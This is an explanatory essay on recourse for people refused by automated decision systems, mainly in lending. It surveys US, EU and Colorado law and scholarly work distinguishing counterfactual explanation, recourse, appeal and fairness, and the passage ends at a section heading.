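> We are unable to approve your request. Our system awards points for the information we consider, and your application did not earn enough of them. You scored poorly compared with other applicants on:
>
> - bank references (insufficient)
> - type of occupation
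> - credit experience (insufficient)
> - recent inquiries on your credit report

The rest of the letter deals mostly with the credit report. It names the bureau and explains the applicant's right to get a free copy and dispute errors. If the lender used a credit score, the applicant also gets the score, the range of possible scores and the main factors that lowered it.

An applicant who reads this letter doesn't know how many bank references would be enough, which occupations score better, or how long to wait before applying again. The letter includes the applicant's credit score but not the score needed for approval. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender doesn't even have to disclose the direction in which a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It can also give "age of automobile" as a reason, provided it is the real reason, even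 if its connection with repaying a loan is unclear. The applicant may not know whether the car was too old or too new.

None of this breaches the statute, because Congress did not require creditors to give instructions along with their reasons. But it did expect the reasons to be of some practical use. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the legislative history of the 1976 amendments shows that refused applicants were to learn "where and how" they fell short. A notice that lists "length of residence" identifies where an applicant fell short but doesn't explain how.

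Regulation B comes closer to recourse in two places. If an application lacks information, the lender can send the applicant a written list of what it needs and a deadline. The applicant then knows exactly what to provide, but providing it guarantees only a decision, not approval, and the lender may refuse the application as incomplete instead of sending the list. A lender can also make a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan. Accepting it gets the applicant credit on the lender's terms, but the lender doesn't have to make a counteroffer or keep it open for any particular length of time.

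### Correcting the data

The FCRA also lets applicants challenge a refusal by correcting the record behind it. How much they can do depends on where the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a lender that refuses a borrower after looking at their rental history. If the history came in a report from a consumer reporting agency, the lender must name the agency, and the borrower can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. For information from most other outside sources, the sample letters in the CFPB appendix mention only a right to ask in writing what kind of information it was.

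A dispute goes to the credit bureau, which had no part in the refusal and can't explain it. The lender can explain it but doesn't control the bureau's records. Neither statute obliges the lender to reconsider the application once the bureau has fixed an error, so the applicant usually has to apply again.

There is little direct evidence on whether people who receive adverse action notices do better the next time they apply. There is better evidence that credit reports contain errors that matter. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports with a researcher's help. About a fifth got at least one error corrected, 13% had their score change as a result, and about 5% moved into a better risk category for car loans. The study supports the right to correct data, but it doesn't show that a notice is enough to get people to use that right, because the participants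 had help and were not a sample of refused applicants.

### What happened to the guidance on AI

The CFPB once applied these rules explicitly to AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that an algorithm's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons for a refusal. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it added that lenders may not tick reasons on the official sample checklist if those reasons are not the real ones.

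Neither circular is in force, because the agency withdrew both in May 2025 along with dozens of other documents. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists the 2023 one. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the agency did not dispute the documents' content. The agency generally no longer wanted to issue guidance, and it left open the possibility of reinstating some of what it had withdrawn.

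The withdrawal left lenders' duties largely intact, because they come from the statute and the regulation. The CFPB commentary still requires reasons that accurately describe the factors a lender actually scored, and it forbids leaving out a principal one. Regulation B changed in July 2026, but not mainly in its rules on refusal notices. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main amendments, which concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes. A lender with a complicated model still owes accurate and specific reasons, though the federal document that spelled this out for AI has been withdrawn.

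### The European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers far more than credit. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people a right to see their data and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 16 gives them a right to have errors in their data corrected.

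These rights left a gap when one company computed a score and another acted on it. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplied a score to a bank, which refused the applicant a loan. When the applicant asked for an explanation, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret and said the decision was the bank's. The Court of Justice rejected that last argument in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, December 2023). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, since the bank doesn't know how the bureau computes the score. The ruling may not cover a lender that gives the score only modest weight.

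*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025) concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a formula nor a description of every computing step would be enough. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must submit the disputed information to the court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests.

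The Court also suggested it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. Such a statement is a counterfactual explanation, and for Mario it could be "with $500 less spending, we would have approved you". But the ruling does not limit such statements to data a person can change, so one about his age could count too.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and public benefits, when the decision significantly affects the person. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also applies when a human makes the final decision. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission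 proposed postponing the rules that classify systems as high-risk, along with most of the duties attached to those systems. The proposal did not name Article 86, but the right depends on that classification and would be hard to use without it, so its practical status is less settled than the GDPR's.

The other is the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states were due to apply through their own laws from 20 November 2026. If a credit assessment involves automated processing, even in part, the consumer can ask the lender for an explanation, respond to it, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. This gives a refused borrower a clearer right to human review than the GDPR does, though the reviewer can still refuse the loan.

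### State laws from January 2027

In the United States, the broadest new rights come from the states. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* describes the replacement as decidedly narrower because it drops the earlier duties to assess impacts, run risk-management programmes and take reasonable care. The new law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

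The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies whenever a system's output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor, so adding a human at the end of the process does not exempt a decision. After an adverse outcome, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision, the system's role in it and the person's rights. The person can then ask how to correct inaccurate data and can request human review.

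The bill requires the reviewer to be trained, have the authority to override the decision, look at the primary evidence and not simply default to the system's output. But the organisation owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and it need not correct scores or predictions, only the facts behind them. The Attorney General enforces the law, and individuals cannot sue under it.

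The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) would require organisations to disclose the principal reasons for a decision, any score they relied on and any inference they drew about the person. The draft's examples have the same weakness as the federal notices. One accepts "credit score and length of employment" as a sufficiently specific reason. In another, a tenant pays a higher deposit because a system gave them a risk score of 82 out of 100. The landlord discloses the score and the data behind it, but the example does not include the score that would have lowered the deposit. The state has since adopted final rules. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), they cover automated decisions about existing loans and set out when a company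 may decline a request for human review.

Lenders in Colorado can send a single notice if their federal adverse action notice also meets the state's requirements. California's privacy regulator has adopted its own rules on significant automated decisions, with compliance also due by 1 January 2027. The rules give people access to information about the decision and, with exceptions, a right to opt out, but exemptions for financial data exclude much ordinary lending.

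### Proposals for evidentiary rights

Some scholars want refused people to have both the reasons for a decision and the means to test it. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) distinguishes five ways a challenge can fail. The person may not know the reason for the decision, or may know it but be unable to check it. They may have evidence but nowhere to take it. The forum may have no standards for deciding the challenge, or the person may win and see nothing corrected. Adverse action notices mainly address the first of these problems.

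Stewart proposes a right to "counterfactual interrogation", which would let a refused person submit altered inputs and see whether the outcome changes, without seeing the model's code. If Mario entered $2,000 for his spending and the system approved him, he would have found his own recourse, although the lender would still be free to change its model before he applied again. He might also have grounds for a complaint if the system approved him when he changed only his postcode.

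To support the proposal, Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 ended cases where they obtained some evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they obtained none. Six of the eight losses among challengers with evidence were claims against online platforms, which US law shields from liability.

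These figures don't show that access helps challengers win. Stewart says the gap is almost certainly due to selection, since people with strong cases and good lawyers are more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. The coding adds to the problem because, in borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is also part of having a good case. Success meant a ruling, a regulatory finding or a settlement of at least $50,000, which is very different from an ordinary applicant getting a loan.

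Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, propose similar "what-if" access. They would also let people see the data used about them and submit facts that the model ignored. Their most unusual demand is that lenders disclose how often equally good models would disagree about the applicant. Suppose a lender could have trained 100 such models and 30 of them would approve Mario. Then 70 are wrong if he should be approved and 30 are wrong if he should be refused, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of judging him wrongly. This is the risk in picking a model, not the probability that this particular refusal was a mistake, but it would give Mario a reason to ask for a closer look.

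Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that the GDPR may already entitle people to this evidence, because they read the right to an explanation as covering anything that helps a person understand the decision. The Court of Justice has not gone that far. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that training many models, opening them to queries and answering every submission could be costly and could expose trade secrets. But they respond that if an organisation can't support a challenge, it may be questionable whether it should automate the decision at all.

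### The rights compared

Existing law is strongest on giving refused people reasons and offers little help with changing the outcome. No law in the table requires an organisation to identify achievable changes that would lead to approval, or to approve someone who makes them.

| Law and status in December 2026 | Reasons | Correction of data | Human review | Path to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
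| US constitutional due process (in force; government decisions only) | Yes | By disputing the facts at a hearing | Yes, sometimes only after the decision | No |
| ECOA and FCRA (in force; credit) | Principal reasons, without amounts or direction | Yes, for credit reports, through the bureau | No | No; counteroffers are voluntary |
| GDPR (in force) | Procedure and principles applied to the person's data | Yes | Yes, for solely automated decisions under a contract or with consent | No; an explanation may show which different data would have changed the result |
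| EU Consumer Credit Directive (due from 20 November 2026, through national law) | Explanation of the assessment | Through the GDPR | Yes, even if automation was only partial | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 (practical start unsettled) | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | Through the GDPR | No | No |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Description of the decision and the system's role | Yes, but not of scores or predictions | To the extent commercially reasonable | No |

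## How recourse differs from explanation and appeal

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* that organisations give a counterfactual explanation to anybody who asks, whether the decision went for or against them. This was years before the Court of Justice suggested that such an explanation might be enough. The explanation describes how the decision would have changed if certain features had been different and everything else had stayed the same. In their example, a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year would have got the loan on £45,000.

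A lender can produce such a statement without describing the inside of its model, which may contain millions of variables. It only has to try other inputs and see which ones change the output. The statement describes what the decision depends on and need not reflect how the world works. Wachter and colleagues mention somebody who trusts people for being Capricorns. If a lender did this, "we would have approved you if you were a Capricorn" would correctly explain a refusal.

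### One statement, three aims

Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change their situation to get a different decision. The income example can help with all three. The applicant learns that income counted against her. If she really earns £46,000, she has grounds to contest the refusal. If she does earn £30,000, she knows that a small pay rise won't be enough.

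Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, describe a case in which no single statement does all this. A bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old, and two counterfactuals are true:

- **Retirement:** the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had been five to ten years younger.
- **Debt:** the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year.

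Suppose the applicant's age weighed most in the bank's decision. An explanation that cites retirement gives the main reason for the refusal, but the applicant cannot become younger. If the bank mentions only debt, the applicant has something to work on but does not learn the main reason, and would probably conclude that the bank objected to their finances.

Both statements are true, but Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call only one of them an explanation because, they argue, understanding something means grasping what it mainly depends on. The Moon's gravity slightly affects an apple falling from a tree, but someone who knew only about the Moon would not understand why ripe apples fall. They think a bank should always give the main reason for a refusal and, if the applicant can't act on that reason, add a recommendation labelled as such.

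This works less well when a decision has no main reason. Mario could get approved by earning $500 more or by spending $500 less. Neither change is more central, and the required margin of $1,000 explains the refusal. If the lender tells him only to spend $500 less, he has a correct way to get approved, but he won't know that a $200 pay cut in the meantime would get him refused again. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh allow for this kind of difficulty, and would use another method if counterfactuals turned out to be a poor way of finding the main reasons.

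They also accept that a good explanation can involve an impossible change. Suppose a medical model would give a patient a better result if they weighed more and had a lower body mass index at the same height. No patient could do this, because body mass index rises with weight. The statement is useless as advice, but it accurately describes the model, and a doctor deciding whether to trust the model would want to know it.

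### Explaining and recommending

Karimi and colleagues begin with two questions a refused applicant might ask: why the lender refused the loan, and what the applicant can do to get it in future. They restate the first more precisely as "What profile would have led to receiving the loan?" and call the answer a contrastive explanation, because it contrasts the refusal with the approval the applicant wanted. They restate the second as a question about which actions would have produced that profile. Its answer is a consequential recommendation, which takes account of an action's further consequences.

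A correct contrastive explanation of Mario's refusal is that he would have been approved with an income of $3,500 and spending of $2,500. But if he spends half of any extra income, as in the earlier example, the correct recommendation is a raise of $1,000 rather than $500.

The lender can find the profile using only its own classifier, but it also needs a causal model to recommend the raise. Karimi and colleagues point out that observational data alone cannot supply one, so a lender can know its own rule and still not know what to advise. Their survey found that the vast majority of work on recourse had produced contrastive explanations and not recommendations. By their distinction, much of what researchers call recourse describes the profile an applicant needs but not how to reach it.

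Sullivan and Verreault-Julien argue that recourse is not a kind of explanation. An explanation should fill a gap in somebody's knowledge, while a recommendation should help them choose from many options. The same sentence can do both, but a good explanation isn't necessarily good advice. They cite work on a simplified model built from the data of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Race was among the features that appeared most often in the counterfactuals that would have changed a person's risk category. This is important to know about the model but useless as a recommendation, so a method designed for recourse would discard it.

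The two papers use "explanation" in different senses, so they seem to disagree about whether someone can get a recommendation without one. Karimi and colleagues hold that every consequential recommendation implies a contrastive explanation, because the recommended action leads to a profile that the classifier would approve, and they count any such profile as enough. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien require an explanation to give the features that counted most against the person, so they hold that a recommendation can fail to explain anything, as Debt does. Both groups would agree that the 65-year-old who hears only about debt has learned of a profile that the bank would approve, but has not learned the main reason for the refusal.

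Whether researchers call recourse explanation or recommendation affects how they should test their methods. Those who regard it as explanation will check how well people understand the decision boundary and favour profiles just across it. Those who regard it as recommendation will check whether people can use the advice, and the most useful advice may lie well beyond the boundary. Mario might find it easier to move in with his brother and save $900 a month than to cut $500 from a dozen small expenses, although the move changes his profile more.

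### Correct data and faulty data

In ordinary English, having recourse often means being able to complain or go to court. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh object that the technical literature has adopted the word without this meaning, which can make advice to applicants look more ethically impressive than it is. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano keep both meanings but distinguish them by whether the data are correct. A person who has defaulted on several loans needs to improve their finances, and they call changing the decision this way recourse "narrowly conceived". A person who repaid every loan but whose record shows a default needs somebody to correct it, which they call appeal.

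They regard appeal and recourse as equally important. In their view, someone with no way to appeal the decisions of a system full of errors is at least as badly off as someone under an error-free system that gives no intelligible way to reverse a refusal.

A flipset can't show which of the two a person needs, because the software that computes it takes the recorded data as true. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano therefore propose a notice that offers both routes. For Mario it might read:

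> We have refused your application. We would have approved it if you spent $2,000 a month or less. If you already do, you can contact our review office to appeal. If you don't, you can reduce your spending by 30 June and apply again.

If Mario really spends $1,900, as in the earlier example of a recording error, he will see the mistake immediately. But he can spot it only because the notice happens to mention the feature with the error. If the notice had listed raising his income to $3,500 instead, he would have had no reason to suspect his spending record.

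Huang and Grote make the same point in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* with a mortgage applicant named Aisha, whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual will reveal the error only if it concerns that ratio and gives a limit that she knows she already meets. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank show applicants their records and ask them to confirm that the records are correct. This would catch the bank's error whichever counterfactual the software picked. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's notice would be better with the applicant's record attached.

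### Changing the next decision or the last one

Faulty data are only one ground for appeal. Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that an organisation revoke, review or correct its decision, or run the procedure again. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, not prove that the decision was wrong.

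They distinguish recourse, which is meant to change a future decision, from contestation, which is meant to change one the organisation has already made. A successful appeal can therefore get Mario his loan without him changing anything in his life or applying again.

Huang and Grote describe recourse as cooperative because the applicant assumes that the refusal was sound and that the advice reflects how the model works. Contestation is adversarial because the applicant suspects a mistake, which the organisation may want to hide because exposing it could damage trust or lead to legal liability.

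They argue that the features useful for contestation and for recourse "tend to be disjoint". To challenge a decision as discriminatory, a person needs to know whether it depended on a feature the organisation should not have used, such as race, gender or age. People usually cannot change these features, so a recourse method leaves them out. A rejected job applicant may be told, accurately, that one more internship would have got them an interview, and still have no grounds for a challenge.

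Huang and Grote's main example is Kyle Behm, whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit. Behm has bipolar disorder and applied for low-skill service jobs where an algorithm used the results of a personality test. He needed the counterfactual that a better test score would have got him an interview, but he also had to show that his illness had lowered his score and that it didn't affect his work. He had reports from previous jobs to support the last point. Another applicant with the same counterfactual but no such reports might have no case.

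However, the same feature can matter for both appeal and recourse. If Aisha's recorded ratio is wrong, she needs the bank to correct it, and if it is right, she needs to reduce it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's notice relies on this overlap. One statement can serve both appeal and recourse when the possible error concerns something the person can change, but not when the complaint is that the decision depended on something they can't change.

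Giving people the main reason for a decision, as Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose, doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant, Kenji, mainly for lack of experience. He would have got the job with one more year of experience, but he would also have got it with the same experience if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to contest the decision on the basis of race, even though race was not the main reason and an extra year of experience was the smallest change that would have got him the job.

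An organisation that wanted to rule out every such complaint would also have to check combinations of features. A model might reject a black woman who would still have been rejected as a white woman or as a black man, but accepted as a white man. Two such features give three combinations to test, counting each feature alone and both together. Ten give 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023, and more if a feature has several possible values.

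Huang and Grote would therefore let people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model, with a caseworker to help choose them. The limit is meant to stop anyone from collecting enough answers to reconstruct the model or infer private information, but it also means that an applicant with a good case may run out of questions before finding the evidence. Stewart defends a similar testing right, arguing that scholars have confused explaining why a decision was made with challenging whether it was correct.

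### What it means for a refusal to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues treat recourse as presuming that the refusal was correct. Mario, a loan applicant, would not have repaid the loan, and he wants to change both that fact and the decision. If he contests the refusal instead, the presumption is that it may have been wrong and that he might have repaid the loan without changing anything.

They give two definitions of an incorrect decision, both based on the lender's own aims. In the notation below, 1 stands for approval and 0 for refusal:

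- y is 1 if the person would repay and 0 if not;
- p(x) is the true probability of repayment for people with features x;
- τ is the lender's threshold, such as 0.8;
- d(x) is the decision that the features warrant, which is 1 if p(x) is above τ and 0 otherwise;
- d̂ is the actual decision, which the lender makes with its own estimate of the probability and the features it has on record.

A decision is normatively contestable if d̂ ≠ y, meaning that the lender refused someone who would repay or approved someone who wouldn't. It is epistemically contestable if d̂ ≠ d(x), meaning that the lender misjudged what the person's true features warrant ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge). Neither implies the other, as the possible cases of a refused applicant show when the threshold is 0.8:

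| True probability of repayment | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Contestable on both grounds | Epistemically contestable only |
| 0.75 | Normatively contestable only | Not contestable; only recourse can help |

Someone in the bottom left cell is a good borrower who looks like a bad one. The lender followed its own standard correctly but still misjudged the person. When the lender decides, nobody can observe who will repay, so applicants have to rely on indirect evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of such evidence that can justify reversing the decision.

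When equally good models disagree about Mario, the chance that a randomly chosen one misjudges him is at least the share of models in the minority, as the earlier example of 100 models showed. That share can never exceed 50%, so disagreement seems a better reason for a review than for an automatic approval.

**Incorrect feature values.** If Mario can prove that he spends $1,900, and the lender's model approves him at that figure, the refusal was epistemically incorrect, provided the model is sound.

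A student accused of cheating might produce evidence that the detection software did not use, such as dated drafts and handwritten notes. Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a hospital's model rates a patient named Yaojun as at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a condition in which people tend to have too much iron. Even if the model is right about 95% of patients, he has good reason to think he is not one of them.

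Evidence of this last kind comes closest to showing that a decision is normatively wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that adding information never increases the expected number of such errors, if the predictions are the best possible both before and after. But a lender rarely has a model that can take in whatever an applicant submits, so in practice the applicant has to negotiate and persuade somebody that the new fact matters enough.

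Counterfactual explanations are not on the list. Suppose Mario's margin were $999 and he learned that one more dollar would get him approved. He might object that two people who differ by a dollar should get the same decision. If he is right, the lender has made an error, but the error might be approving the person with $1,000. Sometimes the objection is mistaken, because a small difference can matter. For example, a lender can have good reason to treat an applicant of 17 differently from one of 18, who can legally sign a contract.

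This conclusion need not conflict with Huang and Grote's view that Kenji can contest his rejection with a single counterfactual, because the two accounts address different questions. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what justifies reversing a decision, and they deliberately set aside objections to the organisation's ethics. A model that used race and predicted accurately could pass both of their tests. Huang and Grote ask only what should trigger a review, and they count the use of race as a ground for one.

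The accounts also differ over whether the lender and the applicant want the same thing. Freiesleben and colleagues suppose that a lender committed to lending to people who will repay should welcome proof that Mario will, though they acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial. Their account is useful for deciding which evidence ought to change a lender's decision. But the lender holds the alternative models and the records and controls access to the classifier, so an applicant facing an unwilling lender is sure to have only the facts that the model ignored.

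A person can also act as though a refusal is correct without believing it. Mario may think the lender misjudged him and still spend less, because an appeal would take months. Wachter and colleagues recognise that people may prefer to change their circumstances when a challenge is expensive or unlikely to succeed. The formal definition of recourse allows for this because it requires only that the classifier stay fixed, not that it be right. But if the refusal was wrong, Mario has had to cut his spending to get a loan that the lender should have given him anyway.

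### Justifying the model as a whole

Huang and Grote use "justification" to mean whether an organisation can defend using a model at all, which concerns everyone the model judges. The answer depends partly on how accurate the model has been over many cases and partly on moral questions, including whether it predicts the right thing. A model that predicts a patient's future health costs, for instance, may be a poor guide to how much care the patient needs. Applicants can't be expected to check this themselves, so Huang and Grote place the burden on developers and the organisations that use the models, whereas in an appeal the person has to find the error.

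A justified model can still be wrong about Yaojun, and one successful appeal doesn't show that a model is unfit for use. Offering recourse doesn't make a model justified either. A lender that approved anyone who wore a tie to the interview would give nearly everybody an easy way to reverse a refusal, but it would have no good reason for its decisions.

| | Question | Time direction | Presumption | Information needed |
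|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Why did the lender refuse Mario? | Past | None; the refusal may be right or wrong | The features that counted most, or the rule itself |
| Justification | Should the lender use this classifier? | All decisions, past and future | None; the lender has to make the case | Accuracy over many cases, what the classifier predicts, and which features it uses |
| Recourse | What can Mario do to get approved? | Future | The refusal stands as correct | Changes open to him, their effects on his other features, and whether the rule will stay the same |
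| Appeal | Should the lender review or reverse this refusal? | Past | The refusal may be wrong | The data on record, relevant facts left out, any dependence on improper features, and disagreement between equally good models |

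## How recourse differs from fairness and non-discrimination

Explanation, recourse and appeal all concern what one applicant can learn or do about one refusal. Whether that refusal was fair or discriminatory depends on how the lender treats other people. Non-discrimination forbids a lender from treating anyone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, either by using the characteristic itself or by applying a rule that hurts one group without good reason. Fairness is broader, and computer scientists have turned parts of it into conditions they can test on a classifier's decisions.

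### Three definitions of fairness

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires a classifier to approve the same share of applicants in every group, regardless of who would repay. Equalized odds requires the approval rate among applicants who would repay to be the same in every group, and likewise among applicants who would default. Equality of opportunity is a weaker condition that applies only to applicants who would repay.

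A classifier can satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. In this invented example, each group has 100 applicants:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 54 (90%) | 27 (90%) |
| Would default | 40 | 70 |
| Approved among those who would default | 4 (10%) | 7 (10%) |
| Approved overall | 58% | 34% |

Equalized odds holds, because the lender approves 90% of the good borrowers and 10% of the bad ones in both groups. Demographic parity fails. To raise group 2's approval rate to 58%, the lender would have to approve 24 more people, but only three of the people it refused in that group would repay.

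Individual fairness compares pairs of people instead of group averages. It requires that similar people get similar decisions, so two applicants with the same finances should get the same answer whatever their surnames. Deciding who counts as similar is difficult. If a lender treats postcode as part of an applicant's finances, two people who differ only in where they live no longer count as similar.

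### Why recourse is a separate good

A lender could toss a coin for every person at birth and follow the result for life. Everybody would have the same chance of approval, and the lender would approve half of each group, half of the good borrowers and half of the bad ones. It would satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds, and arguably individual fairness, but nobody it refused could ever do anything to change the decision.

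Gupta and colleagues also argue in general terms for separating recourse from fairness. They consider recourse a separate good because it concerns agency, however the lender reached its decision. They call it "orthogonal" to the usual definitions of fairness, which apply when the decision is made, while recourse concerns what happens afterwards. We can therefore ask whether people have recourse even under a classifier that is unfair in other ways.

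The timing matters less than they suggest, since a lender can compute who would have recourse before it has refused anyone. A better distinction is that fairness compares different people under the same rule, while recourse compares one person's present profile with the profiles that person could reach. A lender with a single applicant could leave that person without recourse, but it would have no other group to favour. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar contrast, in which work on fair prediction usually treats the people in the data as fixed and adjusts the classifier, whereas work on recourse holds the classifier fixed and lets the people change.

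Venkatasubramanian and Alfano write that computer scientists who study fairness have mostly asked how society distributes goods such as housing. The two also ask what people can fall back on when they lack such a good.

### Equal decisions, unequal distances

A simple example shows that fair decisions don't guarantee equal recourse. Let X be an applicant's monthly income minus the lender's cutoff, in thousands of dollars. Everyone at or above the cutoff would repay and everyone below it would default, so the correct decision depends only on whether X is negative. X is spread evenly between −1 and 1 in group A, and between −4 and 4 in group B.

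The lender approves exactly the people who would repay, who make up half of each group. Because approval rates are equal and the lender makes no errors, demographic parity and equalized odds both hold. Two people with the same income always get the same decision. But the refused members of group A are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and need an average of $500 more a month to be approved, while those of group B are spread evenly between −4 and 0 and need an average of $2,000 more. Three-quarters of the refused people in group B are further from approval than anyone in group A.

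The example adapts one by von Kügelgen and colleagues, who use bell-shaped income distributions in which one group's spread is twice the other's, so its refused members are twice as far from approval on average. They argue that this violates equality of opportunity in the philosophical sense of a level playing field, because members of one group have to work harder for the same result. That conclusion needs a premise about why the incomes differ. Group B also contains the richest applicants, and the numbers don't show whether its poorest members were unlucky, faced barriers or chose to work less. The example does prove that no statistic of approvals and errors can reveal the groups' difference in distance from approval.

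Conversely, demographic parity can fail even when the refused members of two groups are, on average, equally far from approval. Suppose X is spread evenly between −1 and 3 in group C and between −1 and 1 in group D. The refused members of both groups need $500 more on average, but the lender approves 75% of group C and only 50% of group D.

Equalized odds can fail in the same way. Let X run from −1 to 1 in both group E and group F, and suppose that half of the refused people in group F, at every level of income, would have repaid. The lender still approves 50% of each group, and refused people are still $500 short on average. But it approves everyone in group E who would repay, and only two-thirds of those in group F who would.

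### Discrimination with and without recourse

Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has ever defaulted on a loan, that 10% of every racial group and of both sexes have defaulted, and that these people are much less likely to repay. The rule doesn't use a protected characteristic or refuse any of these groups more often than another. But nobody can undo a past default, so the people it refuses have no recourse, which makes this a case of preclusion without discrimination. If past defaults were more common in one group, perhaps because lenders had charged its members higher interest, the lender would also have to justify the rule's unequal effect.

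A person can also have recourse and still face discrimination. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano mention an African-American job-seeker who changes their name so that employers will take their CV seriously, and a real screening tool that favoured applicants named Jared. People can change their names, so an applicant who gets an interview by doing so has recourse under the formal definition. Software would probably put the new name at the top of the flipset, since changing a name takes less effort than earning another degree. The employer would still be discriminating, and the applicant would be following advice to hide the trait it discriminates against.

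Venkatasubramanian and Alfano use the example to ask when an applicant is exercising recourse and when they are gaming the system. Their answer depends on the word "relevant". The name is relevant to the classifier because changing it changes the result, but it should not be relevant to who gets the job. They think that manipulating such an unfair classifier may be justified. Even then, the applicant has to do something that a person with the same CV and a favoured name would not. Recourse leaves it to the applicant to make a change, whereas remedying the discrimination requires the employer to change its rule.

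### Equalizing recourse between groups

Although recourse is a different good from fairness, people can still ask whether an organisation distributes it fairly. Gupta and colleagues think it should be roughly equal between groups, partly because an organisation could otherwise offer one group token recourse while covertly discriminating against it. They define a refused person's recourse as the distance from that person's profile to the nearest profile the classifier would approve:

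r(x) = the smallest d(x, x′) such that h(x′) = +1

Here h is the classifier and d measures distance. The gap between two groups is the difference between their average values of r(x), taken over refused members only. For groups A and B, the gap is $2,000 − $500 = $1,500. It is zero for C and D, and for E and F.

This definition drops A(x), the set of actions open to the person. Gupta and colleagues omit it deliberately, because they want to compare groups rather than write a flipset for an individual. But distance then counts as recourse even if it is measured along a feature that the person can't change. Suppose the refused members of one group are workers who can take extra shifts, and those of another are pensioners on fixed incomes. If both groups are $500 short, the gap between them is zero, although only the workers can do much about the shortfall.

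Budde and colleagues simulated loan applicants modelled on German credit data, using a search that accepted only plausible new profiles. When applicants could act on all four of the features that the model treated as changeable, the search found a successful action for 96% of them. The figure fell to 54% when each person could act on only two of those features, chosen at random, and to 22% with only one. If members of one group can typically act on fewer features, they will have recourse much less often, even if the groups' distances are equal.

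Gupta and colleagues conclude that closing the gap requires moving the classifier's boundary. They considered choosing flipsets so that the recommended changes would be equally hard for both groups, but rejected the idea because people in the better-placed group could still make the easier changes. Equalizing the advice would only mean recommending unnecessarily hard changes to that group.

In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) want similar people to receive similar advice, and different groups to have equally many options and an equal chance of success. In their example, two applicants have comparable finances, but one is advised to earn $10,000 more and the other to add a co-signer and improve their credit score. They treat this difference as a sign of bias. It may be, but a lender could also give different advice because it had asked both applicants what they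 could realistically change, as Budde and colleagues recommend.

### How the method works and how well

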